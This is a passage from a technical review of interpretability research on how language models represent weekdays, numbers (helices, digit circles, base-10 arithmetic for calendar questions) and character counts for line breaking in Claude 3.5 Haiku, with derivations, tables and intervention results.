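This test included only excerpts that ended in one of the seven day names, so it can't rule out that other words lie between the days, as "weekend" does in the Mistral SAE. A separate cluster for "weekend" would still fit the discrete account, as an eighth point on the ring.

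### Why early and late steering disagree

The smooth results of Wurgaft and colleagues and the steps found by Gupta and colleagues come from different places in the model. In an arithmetic question, the day token holds the starting day, and the last token of the prompt comes to hold the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the answer at layer 28, only a few layers before the output. The logits depend fairly directly on the activation there, so a smooth path gives a smooth change in the probabilities whether or not the model normally produces the activations along it.

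Gupta and colleagues mostly steered the day token at layer 2. The many later layers could then amplify some differences and suppress others. A point slightly off Monday can have the same effect as Monday, and a small further step can change the effect to Tuesday's.

They confirmed this on the arithmetic prompts that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the day token at layer 2 changed the output in steps, while steering the last token at layer 28 changed it smoothly. Changing the day token steered the answer about 70% of the time through layer 14, but had no effect by layer 22. Changing the last token had no effect until layer 18 and steered the answer 83% of the time by layer 31. The two experiments are therefore consistent. The early-layer result is more informative about how the model interprets a day, because the late-layer result mainly concerns how an almost finished answer becomes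 a set of probabilities.

Gupta and colleagues list several limits of their work. Researchers don't fully understand why plateaus occur, so low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign that activations are natural. Day names contribute much, though not all, of the sevenfold pattern. The high sensitivity between days might also depend on how the spline interpolates between them, although the same concern would apply to anyone who steers along such a curve. And the days of the week are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

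### Where the order comes from

If the days of the week are seven separate points, they could take any arrangement, so the fact that they form a ring in calendar order still needs an explanation. Jake Mendel's post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), written at Apollo Research, argued that superposition theory cannot provide one.

Mendel asks what it would take to explain an activation space so that someone else could build a copy of it. On the standard account, the explanation would list the features, describe when each is active and assign them random, nearly perpendicular directions. The copy would have the right features active on every input, but the days of the week would be in no particular order, so any later layers that use the order could not work with the copy. The explanation could instead include the exact directions from an SAE, but Mendel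 doesn't accept an enormous table of unexplained numbers as an explanation.

Superposition theory could accommodate a group of related directions that are close together, but Mendel points out that the days are also arranged in order. Mendel considers three ways forward: explaining each shape separately, adding a theory of placement to superposition, or replacing superposition with a new theory.

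Mendel's post mentions a possible reply: specify the correlations between features and treat everything else about their directions as random. A later reviewer objected that this is "giving the entire game away", because a full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves. For vectors of equal length, the cosines between all pairs determine the arrangement, apart from rotation or reflection.

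Given this objection, the question becomes where the cosines come from. If researchers have to measure them in the trained model, Mendel's complaint stands. If the cosines follow from how often the features occur together in text, the theory of superposition may only need a more realistic description of the data. Two studies from 2026 support the second possibility.

#### Useful interference

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia, and the network had to compress this list into fewer dimensions and then restore it. The estimate for word $i$ is

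$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big( \|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i \Big) ,$$

where $b_i$ is a learned constant. In the standard account, the sum is interference and can only do harm. But "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage. If their directions have a positive inner product, the presence of "December" becomes evidence for "Christmas", and the interference helps. For 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better with the rest of the passage than without it.

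Months that are close in the calendar appear together more often than distant ones. Principal component analysis of the word lists alone puts the months on a circle, and the directions learned by a network with 1,000 dimensions also form a circle.

The circle depends on how scarce the dimensions are. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, they used pairs of opposite directions, as in the earlier toy models. With twelve, every feature had its own dimension. In the networks trained on text, the directions for the months also moved closer to right angles with each other as the number of dimensions grew, while Roman numerals kept their order up to a higher number of dimensions.

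Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, also favors arrangements that follow the correlations. Storing $m$ features separately, with a ReLU to remove interference, requires directions of about unit length, so their squared lengths add up to about $m$. Projecting the data onto its $d$ main directions requires a total of only $d$.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish this case from circles that a network learns in order to compute something. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "January", is present, and any geometry among such features comes from correlations. A value-coding feature is a number required for a computation, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. They trained a network to report the relative positions of American cities, using data in which no cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, and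 a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the coordinates and removed the rest of the representation, and to 22% when they removed only the coordinates.

By this test, the months in their networks are presence-coding features, because the months' arrangement matches how often they occur together. The result may not apply directly to weekday tokens in a transformer. A passage can contain several months, but a day token names only one day, so the features for the seven names cannot support one another on that token.

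#### Symmetry

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle mathematically for word embeddings, which are models that assign each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. Such models approximately represent the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} ,$$

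where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of the single words. The key assumption is symmetry: for two months, $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Every row of the matrix is then a shifted copy of the row above, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves.

The same argument can be applied to the seven days. Let $C_r$ be the entry for two days that are $r$ days apart. After subtracting their average, the vector for day $i$ has three pairs of coordinates,

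$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\lambda_n}{7}} \left( \cos\frac{2\pi n i}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n i}{7} \right), \qquad n = 1, 2, 3,$$

with

$$\lambda_n = C_0 + 2\sum_{r=1}^{3} C_r \cos\frac{2\pi n r}{7} .$$

The pair with $n = 1$ is the familiar circle. The other two go around two or three times a week, and Karkada and colleagues identify such faster waves with the ripples that researchers have seen in other curved representations.

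If the association between days halves with each day of distance, the four values of $C_r$ are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The circle then accounts for 61% of the variance, and the remaining 39% lies in four further dimensions. If all pairs of different days were equally associated, the three values of $\lambda_n$ would be equal, so no circle would account for more variance than another, and the seven points would all be the same distance apart.

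The predicted curves for months closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. The circle also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, as long as the embedding had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects how often many other words appear. Those words still carry enough information to put the months in order.

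These derivations weaken Mendel's argument for calendar words, since the order follows from how people use those words. They also weaken the inference from a circle to a continuous feature, because the derivation for months needs only twelve words with the right statistics and no intermediate values between them. But it explains only why the order exists. The evidence that a model can use the order is still the interventions by Engels and colleagues.

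### One feature or seven

The two readings give different feature counts. If the days form one two-dimensional feature, they add one to $m$ and take up two dimensions. If they are seven correlated scalar features, they add seven to $m$, and the number of dimensions they take up depends on their directions.

| Reading | Features added to $m$ | Dimensions | Variance of "the day is Tuesday" that a linear readout can explain |
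|---|---|---|---|
| One feature in a plane | 1, with two coordinates | 2 | one third |
| Seven scalar features with directions in the same plane | 7 | 2 | one third |
| Seven scalar features whose directions also differ outside the plane | 7 | up to 6, plus one for what all days share | up to all of it |

The last column assumes that the days are equally common and ignores interference from other features. In a flat circle, Tuesday's direction has a cosine of 0.62 with Monday's and Wednesday's, so a linear readout for Tuesday also responds strongly to those two days. A threshold can still pick out Tuesday, because no other day's point lies as far in that direction.

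The first two rows describe the same activations, and choosing between them is partly a matter of definition. The strict definition of irreducibility doesn't settle the choice, because it would class seven isolated points as a mixture. Gupta and colleagues show that position on the ring has seven meaningful values, but a single feature can have seven values. The interventions by Engels and colleagues favor treating the plane as a unit, since changing its two coordinates together was enough to change the day. Gupta and colleagues also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, so a model that has a circular representation may not calculate with it.

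Whether the days occupy two dimensions or six is an empirical question. Wurgaft and colleagues saw jumps when steering along a straight line, which suggests that the days are not confined to a plane. If they lay on a flat circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would still pass the angles of Tuesday and Wednesday in order, so a simple linear readout would favor each in turn. If the seven directions also differ outside the plane, the middle of the line can be a blend of Monday and Thursday with little of the days between. The faster waves in the derivation by Karkada and colleagues would supply those extra dimensions. A count based on the visible circle may therefore miss up to four dimensions.

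The days are sparse whether they are counted as one circular feature or seven scalar features. If one token in a thousand names a day, the circular feature has a density of 0.001 and the seven scalar features have an average density of about 0.00014. In both cases, one feature is active on a token that names a day, so the contribution to $k$ is the same. But the seven scalar features would violate the assumption that features are active independently, because a token that names one day does not name any of the other six.

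## Numbers as helices and digits

The days of the week could be counted as one feature or seven. Whole numbers below 100 would take 100 directions if each had its own feature, and a model must also distinguish neighbouring numbers to add correctly. Several language models appear to store numbers more compactly, as a position on a line combined with positions on circles of different periods.

### A line and several circles

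Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the residual stream on the token for a number $a$ as $x = C\,B(a)$, where $C$ is a matrix with nine columns and

$$B(a) = \left( a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \;\text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100 \right) .$$

The period $T$ is the number of steps the point takes to go once around its circle. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalized helix. The number 27 is at 27 on the line and at the following points on the circles:

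| Period | Angle of 27 | Point for 27 | Distance to the point for 28 | Numbers below 100 that share the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 1.18 | 20 |
| 10 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 0.62 | 10 |
| 100 | 97.2° | (−0.13, 0.99) | 0.06 | 1 |

The circle with period 100 gives every number below 100 its own position, but 27 and 28 are so close together on it that a little noise would confuse them. The circle with period 10 puts them ten times further apart, although it puts 27, 37 and 77 at the same point. The circles with short periods therefore determine the last digit, and the circle with period 100 and the line give the approximate size.

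The line takes one dimension and the four circles take two each, for a total of nine. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the code uses only eight. One feature per number would need 100 directions. These could overlap in fewer than 100 dimensions, since a token represents only one number, but separate directions would not make addition easier. On a circle, adding 8 is the same rotation from any starting point. At period 10, adding 8 to 27 moves the angle from 252° to 180°, the angle for a last digit of 5. At period 100, it moves the angle from 97.2° to 126°, the angle for 35.

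### Waves and digits

Two studies from 2024 had already found parts of this structure. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add two numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% correctly. For the attention heads and the MLP (the block of neurons) in each layer, they separately calculated how much each raised the logit of every possible answer, then split the result into waves along the number line. The strongest high-frequency waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

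They then removed either the slow waves, with periods longer than about ten, or the fast ones.

| Blocks altered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. The useful number vectors came from pre-training on text. GPT-2 small reached 54% accuracy when Zhou and colleagues trained it on addition from scratch, but 100% when they gave it the number vectors of a pre-trained model and kept them fixed.

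In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) started from the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if the model had got a single digit wrong. They trained a probe for each digit that maps the activation to one of ten points on a circle. The probes recovered every digit of a held-out number in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was 20% or less, and a probe that mapped the whole value to a single circle succeeded in under 1% of cases.

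To test whether the model uses these circles, they moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to that digit and leave the others unchanged. The output was exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, compared with under 1% for a similar intervention on a linear representation of the value. Roughly another third of outputs were close. The digit circles therefore affect the model's output, but other information about the number probably survived the change.

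The digit and helix accounts both represent the last digit on a circle with period 10, but they differ on the tens digit. In a pure digit code, all numbers from 20 to 29 are at 72° on the tens circle, while on the helix they spread from 72° to 104.4°.

This difference is hard to detect with a digit probe. If a model stores only the circle with period 100, the best-fitting linear probe for the tens digit turns every angle back by 16.2°, so 27 lands at 81°, which is closer to the point for 2 (72°) than to the point for 3 (108°). Without noise, every number below 100 would land nearest its correct digit, so the probe would work perfectly even though the model has no separate code for tens. The flip can't distinguish the two codes either, because half a turn takes 27 to 77 in both. The probe's mistakes could distinguish them, because on a helix they should be most common for numbers ending in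 0 or 9.

### Testing the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. They tested the helix in three steps:

1. They collected the activations on the token for $a$, reduced them to 100 principal components, and found the matrix $C$ by linear regression.
2. They ran the model on a different sum, $a' + b$, and replaced the activation on $a'$ with the helix's prediction for $a$.
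3. They measured how much this raised the logit of $a + b$.

They repeated the test on other tasks and with other nine-dimensional descriptions of the activation. The table gives the largest effect in any layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Actual activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
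| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the actual activation for addition, but only 66% for multiplication by 1.5. Ordinary principal components did better on three of the tasks, so the activations contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

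For addition, several controls support the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and found that it still worked on the rest, but it failed when they shuffled the order of the numbers. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. When they fitted the circle with period 100 without any number ending in 3, the missing numbers fell roughly where they should. For example, 93 landed between 89 and 95. This is evidence of a regular curve through the whole numbers, but it doesn't show that the model uses the points in between, such as 27.5.

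The choice of periods is less certain. They included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The wave with period 2 was prominent when they analysed 360 numbers but disappeared with 361. The interventions nevertheless suggest that it matters.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating the circles, a method known as the Clock algorithm from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a + b$, and the MLPs from layer 19 onwards convert it into logits. The middle step could rely on the identity

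$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta ,$$

but they could not find this calculation in the model.

Their account covers much of what GPT-J does when it adds. Twenty of its 448 attention heads produced 84% of the total effect of the heads, and 11 of its 28 MLPs produced 95% of the total effect of the MLPs. With only 1% of the neurons active and the rest fixed at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of those neurons with a formula based on the helices preserved about 75% of their performance. The helix for $a + b$ explained less in Llama, so Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses a modified algorithm.

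GPT-J's mistakes also fit the geometry. Among its wrong numerical answers, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high. On four circles of equal radius, the numbers nearest to 27 are 17 and 37, because they differ from it only on the circle with the longest period. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the model failed to carry.

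A line would be a poor basis for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to GPT-J's number vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Addition along this line was correct less than 20% of the time for answers below 100, while GPT-J was correct more than 80% of the time. For a readout of numbers from 0 to 99, an $R^2$ of 0.997 means a typical error of about 1.6, but exact answers require errors below one half.

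### Magnitude on a compressed scale

The line in the helix may also be compressed at larger numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In Llama's best layers, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variance in these distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 11 are as far apart as 100 and 110, so precision falls as numbers grow.

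Kantamneni and Tegmark found that values along the main direction of variation in an early layer of GPT-J were roughly linear for numbers from 0 to 99. But the distances between the numbers' representations grew more slowly than the numerical differences, and the values jumped at 100. Their results could therefore be compatible with some compression, although the two studies used different models and layers.

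Cacioli concludes that digits matter less than magnitude, but the choice of numbers favors this result. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, 16 are multiples of 10, which all fall at the same point on each of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The comparison also measured how many digits a number has, not which digits they are. The results support a compressed code for approximate size, but they can't show that the circles for the last digit are small or absent.

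Cacioli also pushed activations along the direction that best predicted magnitude. In early layers, this affected the models' comparisons of quantities 4.1 times as much as a push in a random direction. In later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. The models might still use magnitude in later layers in a way that a push along one direction does not reveal.

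### Months and weekdays in base 10

Calendar questions are a sharper test of whether a model computes with the geometry of its representations. Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle, so it could find the month six months after August by rotating that circle. August is at 240°, and adding 180° for six months gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the angle for February. Or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 into February. If it used rotation, it would never compute the number 14, and it couldn't distinguish a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, because both give September.

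Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama uses the second method for months, weekdays and hours. They first searched for small subspaces that each hold one part of the question. If a subspace holds the starting month, copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. On the last token, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the answer succeeded. Ordinary addition showed a similar pattern in the same layer.

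They then copied the answer's subspace between tasks. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, it output the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different answers, although both correspond to September. Copying in the other direction, from $6 + 8$ into a question about months, made the model answer "February". This direction worked at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks. On the month task, it worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

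Some wrong answers also came from the conversion step. On month questions that Llama got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the copied activation still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases.

The circles at this stage have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, with no sign of 7, 12 or 24. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall on the same point of every circle, which may explain the extra hundred. Feucht and colleagues found these circles with probes trained only on ordinary addition, then used the same probes to steer the answers to calendar questions. Steering needed ten times the natural strength, so other information probably contributes to the answers.

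They traced most of the calculation in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The neurons form groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing those two shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

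Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading varied with the starting month, day or hour and the other varied with the amount to add. The identity for $\cos(\alpha + \beta)$ requires products of this kind, although Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons implement it.

### A geometry that is present and a geometry that is used

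Feucht and colleagues recovered the weekday circle on the day token in every layer. On the last token, where the addition takes place, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the sum was complete. The weekday circle therefore seems to represent the input and later the answer, while other circles are used for the calculation.

This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the model's answer by moving the day token's activation around the weekday circle. Moving the activation changes which day the model converts into a number, so the interventions show that the model uses the circle, but not that it adds by rotation.

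A periodic pattern can also be present without being readable by a linear probe. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every kind of language model they tested. The same waves appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. But when they trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text, a linear probe could recover the last digit from only some of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance even though its period-10 wave was stronger.

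For example, suppose a model stores a number on a line as $A$ times its last digit plus $B$ times the number of complete tens. If $A = 1$ and $B = 0.01$, 27 is stored as 7.02 and the last digit is easy to read. If $A = B = 1$, 27 is stored as 9, as are 18, 36 and 45. The average positions for the ten last digits are equally far apart in both cases, so the wave with period 10 is equally strong, but in the second case numbers with different last digits can share a position. Fu and colleagues prove that a wave is necessary for a linear readout of the remainder but never sufficient by itself.

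Replacing every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to overall frequency, left the waves in place but reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. Number frequencies alone can therefore produce the waves, but the probe's ability to read digits depends on the context in which numbers occur. Neither result shows which representations a model uses to compute. Feucht and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this, because the two methods of calendar arithmetic predict different outputs when the sum is copied into another task.

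Their evidence comes from one model and from questions that require adding forward in time. They also do not establish how Llama converts a sum such as 14 back into a month.

### Sparse, but never one-dimensional

These studies used prompts about numbers, so they don't measure how often the representation is active in ordinary text. As a rough guide, Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents, or twelve per document. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, about one token in a hundred names such a number. The true density is higher, because the model also carries quantities forward to other tokens. In a calendar question, the sum is present on the last token even though no numeral appears there. Unless such cases are very common, the representation is still sparse over the whole corpus, although it may be dense in a table of figures.

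When the representation is active, it can't reduce to a single direction, because every number lies on all four circles at once and no point on a circle has both coordinates equal to zero. The number itself is enough to locate a point on the curve, but the curve bends through all nine dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, count the dimensions of the subspace that contains such a curve. In their model, superposition begins when the total over all features exceeds $d$. By this measure, numbers below 100 count as nine dimensions, or eight without the empty sine.

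Whether they also count as one feature depends on the code. In a pure digit code, the units and tens are independent if all numbers below 100 are equally common, so they would be separate features under the definition by Engels and colleagues. On the helix, the point on the largest circle determines the points on all the others, so the circles can't be independent. But if noise blurs neighbouring numbers on the largest circle, most of this dependence disappears, and the two codes would have almost the same separability score.

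## Counting characters in a line

A running count is a whole number and, like token position, it changes with nearly every token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traced one such count through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. (Gurnee also led the study of context neurons.) The model uses the count to break lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails, scanned articles and court rulings.

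### The task

To decide whether to start a new line, a language model needs the number of characters since the last newline, $n$, the line width, $L$, and the length of the next word. It has to work these out from tokens alone, which aren't labeled with their length and don't show where the page ends.

In the main example, the lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the word doesn't fit, and Haiku gives a newline a probability of 0.79.

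Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes alone and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used a ten-million-latent crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, and learned from its latents which quantities to look for.

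### From token lengths to a count

The vectors that enter the first layer already contain the length of each token. Attention heads then have to add up the lengths since the last newline. A single head could do this by giving each token since the newline a weight of $\alpha$, giving the remaining weight to the newline, and copying from each token a fixed vector multiplied by the token's character count. Its output would be $\alpha n$ times that vector, where $n$ is the number of characters since the newline. This puts the count on a straight line and works for at most $1/\alpha$ tokens.

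Haiku's heads do something similar, but the counting is split among them. Each head attends only to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head in layer 0 attends to the newline for about four tokens, while its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, the line must be about eight tokens long, so its output indicates a count near 40. It shifts this estimate down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long.

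The output of each of these heads lies almost along a single line, but the lines point in different directions, so the sum of the outputs traces a curve. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

### The curve and its ten latents

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in these averages. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve like a helix, and in the next three they form a more complicated curve. The full curve bends through six dimensions, but it is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number locates any point on it.

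Ten latents cover the curve, and each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows. Two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time, and the ten together closely reconstruct all 150 averages.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses this subspace. Setting its components to zero in one early layer greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a newline, and had little effect otherwise. In the second test, the researchers changed the apparent count at the end of the "aluminum" example, replacing the activation $x$ with

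$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_n ,$$

where $\mu_n$ is the average activation for count $n$. They did this in three early layers and on the last two tokens. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The first result also bears on superposition. Removing a subspace should harm every feature that shares it, so the small effect on other tokens suggests that few important features share this one. Gurnee and colleagues expected this because the count is so densely active. However, an average could hide weak effects on many rare features.

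### Comparing the count with the width

Newline tokens have their own set of latents for the length of the line that just ended. The model computes this length in much the same way as the character count, but with a partly different set of attention heads. How it combines the lengths of several earlier lines is unknown.

To find out how much room is left, the model compares the two curves inside attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. The current token supplies the query and the last newline supplies the key. On a single circle with period $T$, where $u(n)$ is the point for the number $n$ and $R(\varepsilon)$ turns it forward by $\varepsilon$ characters, the comparison is

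$$u(L) \cdot R(\varepsilon)\, u(n) = \cos\frac{2\pi (L - n - \varepsilon)}{T} .$$

This score is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. The model could not get this signal by storing $n$ and $L$ as plain magnitudes along a single direction, because their product would keep growing with both instead of peaking near the end of the line.

The measurements fit this account. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25, and they match best when the two numbers are equal. One boundary head's query and key matrices raise the cosine to almost 1 and shift the best match to a width slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

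Haiku uses several heads with different offsets because a single head's output is nearly the same for some different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters remaining. Each head's output varies almost along a line, but the sum of three heads' outputs forms a two-dimensional curve on which all distances are well separated. Changing the position on this curve also changed the prediction of a newline.

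The last step combines the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. On real text, this boundary identified the correct line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some latents are active only when the likely next word is too long, and they raise the probability of a newline. Others are active when the word just fits, and they lower that probability.

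The mechanism also implies that inserting certain characters can disrupt the model's prediction. Some of the counting heads treat "@@" as a starting point, because it is a marker in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the line, drew those heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character insertions, most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it strongly were mostly symbols from code, and they also tended to draw the heads' attention away from the newline.

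### Why the curve bends

A model could store the character count along a straight line, and a linear probe does predict the count from Haiku's residual stream with an $R^2$ of 0.985. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, the probe's typical error is still about five characters, which is enough to misjudge whether a short word fits.

If the model represented the character count along a single direction, it would have to fit 150 values on one line. Making that line longer wouldn't help much, because the model rescales its vectors. If each count had its own direction instead, neighbouring counts would be easy to tell apart, but the representation would take 150 dimensions. It would also be fragile, because mistaking 42 for 43 would change the activation as much as mistaking 42 for 142.

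The next table compares codes for 150 counts, with every point within distance 1 of the centre. The two middle rows treat the counts as if they went around a circle, to simplify the calculation.

| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Curve with three frequencies | 6 | 0.090 |
| One direction per count | 150 | 1.41 |

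The curve in six dimensions separates neighbours about seven times as well as the line, and it uses a small fraction of the dimensions that separate directions would need. Winding back and forth lets a longer curve fit into the same space, which leaves more room between neighbours, as long as distant parts of the curve don't come too close together.

### Where the ripples come from

This compromise affects the cosine similarities between the directions for different counts. Ideally, each direction would be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. In Haiku, the cosine is positive for nearby counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts even further apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and describe the curve as rippled.

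The pattern follows from having too few dimensions. On a circle, a narrow peak of similarity is a sum of waves of many frequencies, just as a short click contains many tones. Each frequency takes two dimensions, so six dimensions have room for three. The best approximation keeps the strongest waves, which for a smooth peak are the slowest. With equal weights, the point at angle $\theta$ is

$$u(\theta) = (\cos\theta,\; \sin\theta,\; \cos 2\theta,\; \sin 2\theta,\; \cos 3\theta,\; \sin 3\theta) .$$

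Because $\cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b = \cos(a - b)$, the inner product of two points that are an angle $x$ apart is

$$u(\theta) \cdot u(\theta + x) = \cos x + \cos 2x + \cos 3x .$$

| $x$ | $\cos x$ | $\cos 2x$ | $\cos 3x$ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 74° | 0.28 | −0.85 | −0.74 | −1.32 |
| 90° | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 120° | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
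| 127° | −0.60 | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

All three waves peak together only at 0°, where the similarity is 3. The similarity falls to its lowest value at 74°, rises to just above zero at 127°, and falls again to −1 at 180°. Higher-frequency waves would cancel these ripples, but the space has too few dimensions to include them.

This code also suits the boundary heads, because one matrix can shift all the counts by the same amount. The matrix rotates the three planes by $\varepsilon$, $2\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$, which moves every point along the curve by the same angle. Most curves that span six dimensions have no such matrix.

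Haiku's curve only roughly fits this form, since its counts don't wrap around and its resolution gets coarser along the line. Even so, sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as that number of components can. Gurnee and colleagues also got ripples from a simulation that contains no language. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and let each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest.

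In superposition theory, the ripples are interference, but they do less harm than interference between ordinary features because a token has only one count. The readout for the true count still gives the highest value as long as no ripple comes close to the main peak.

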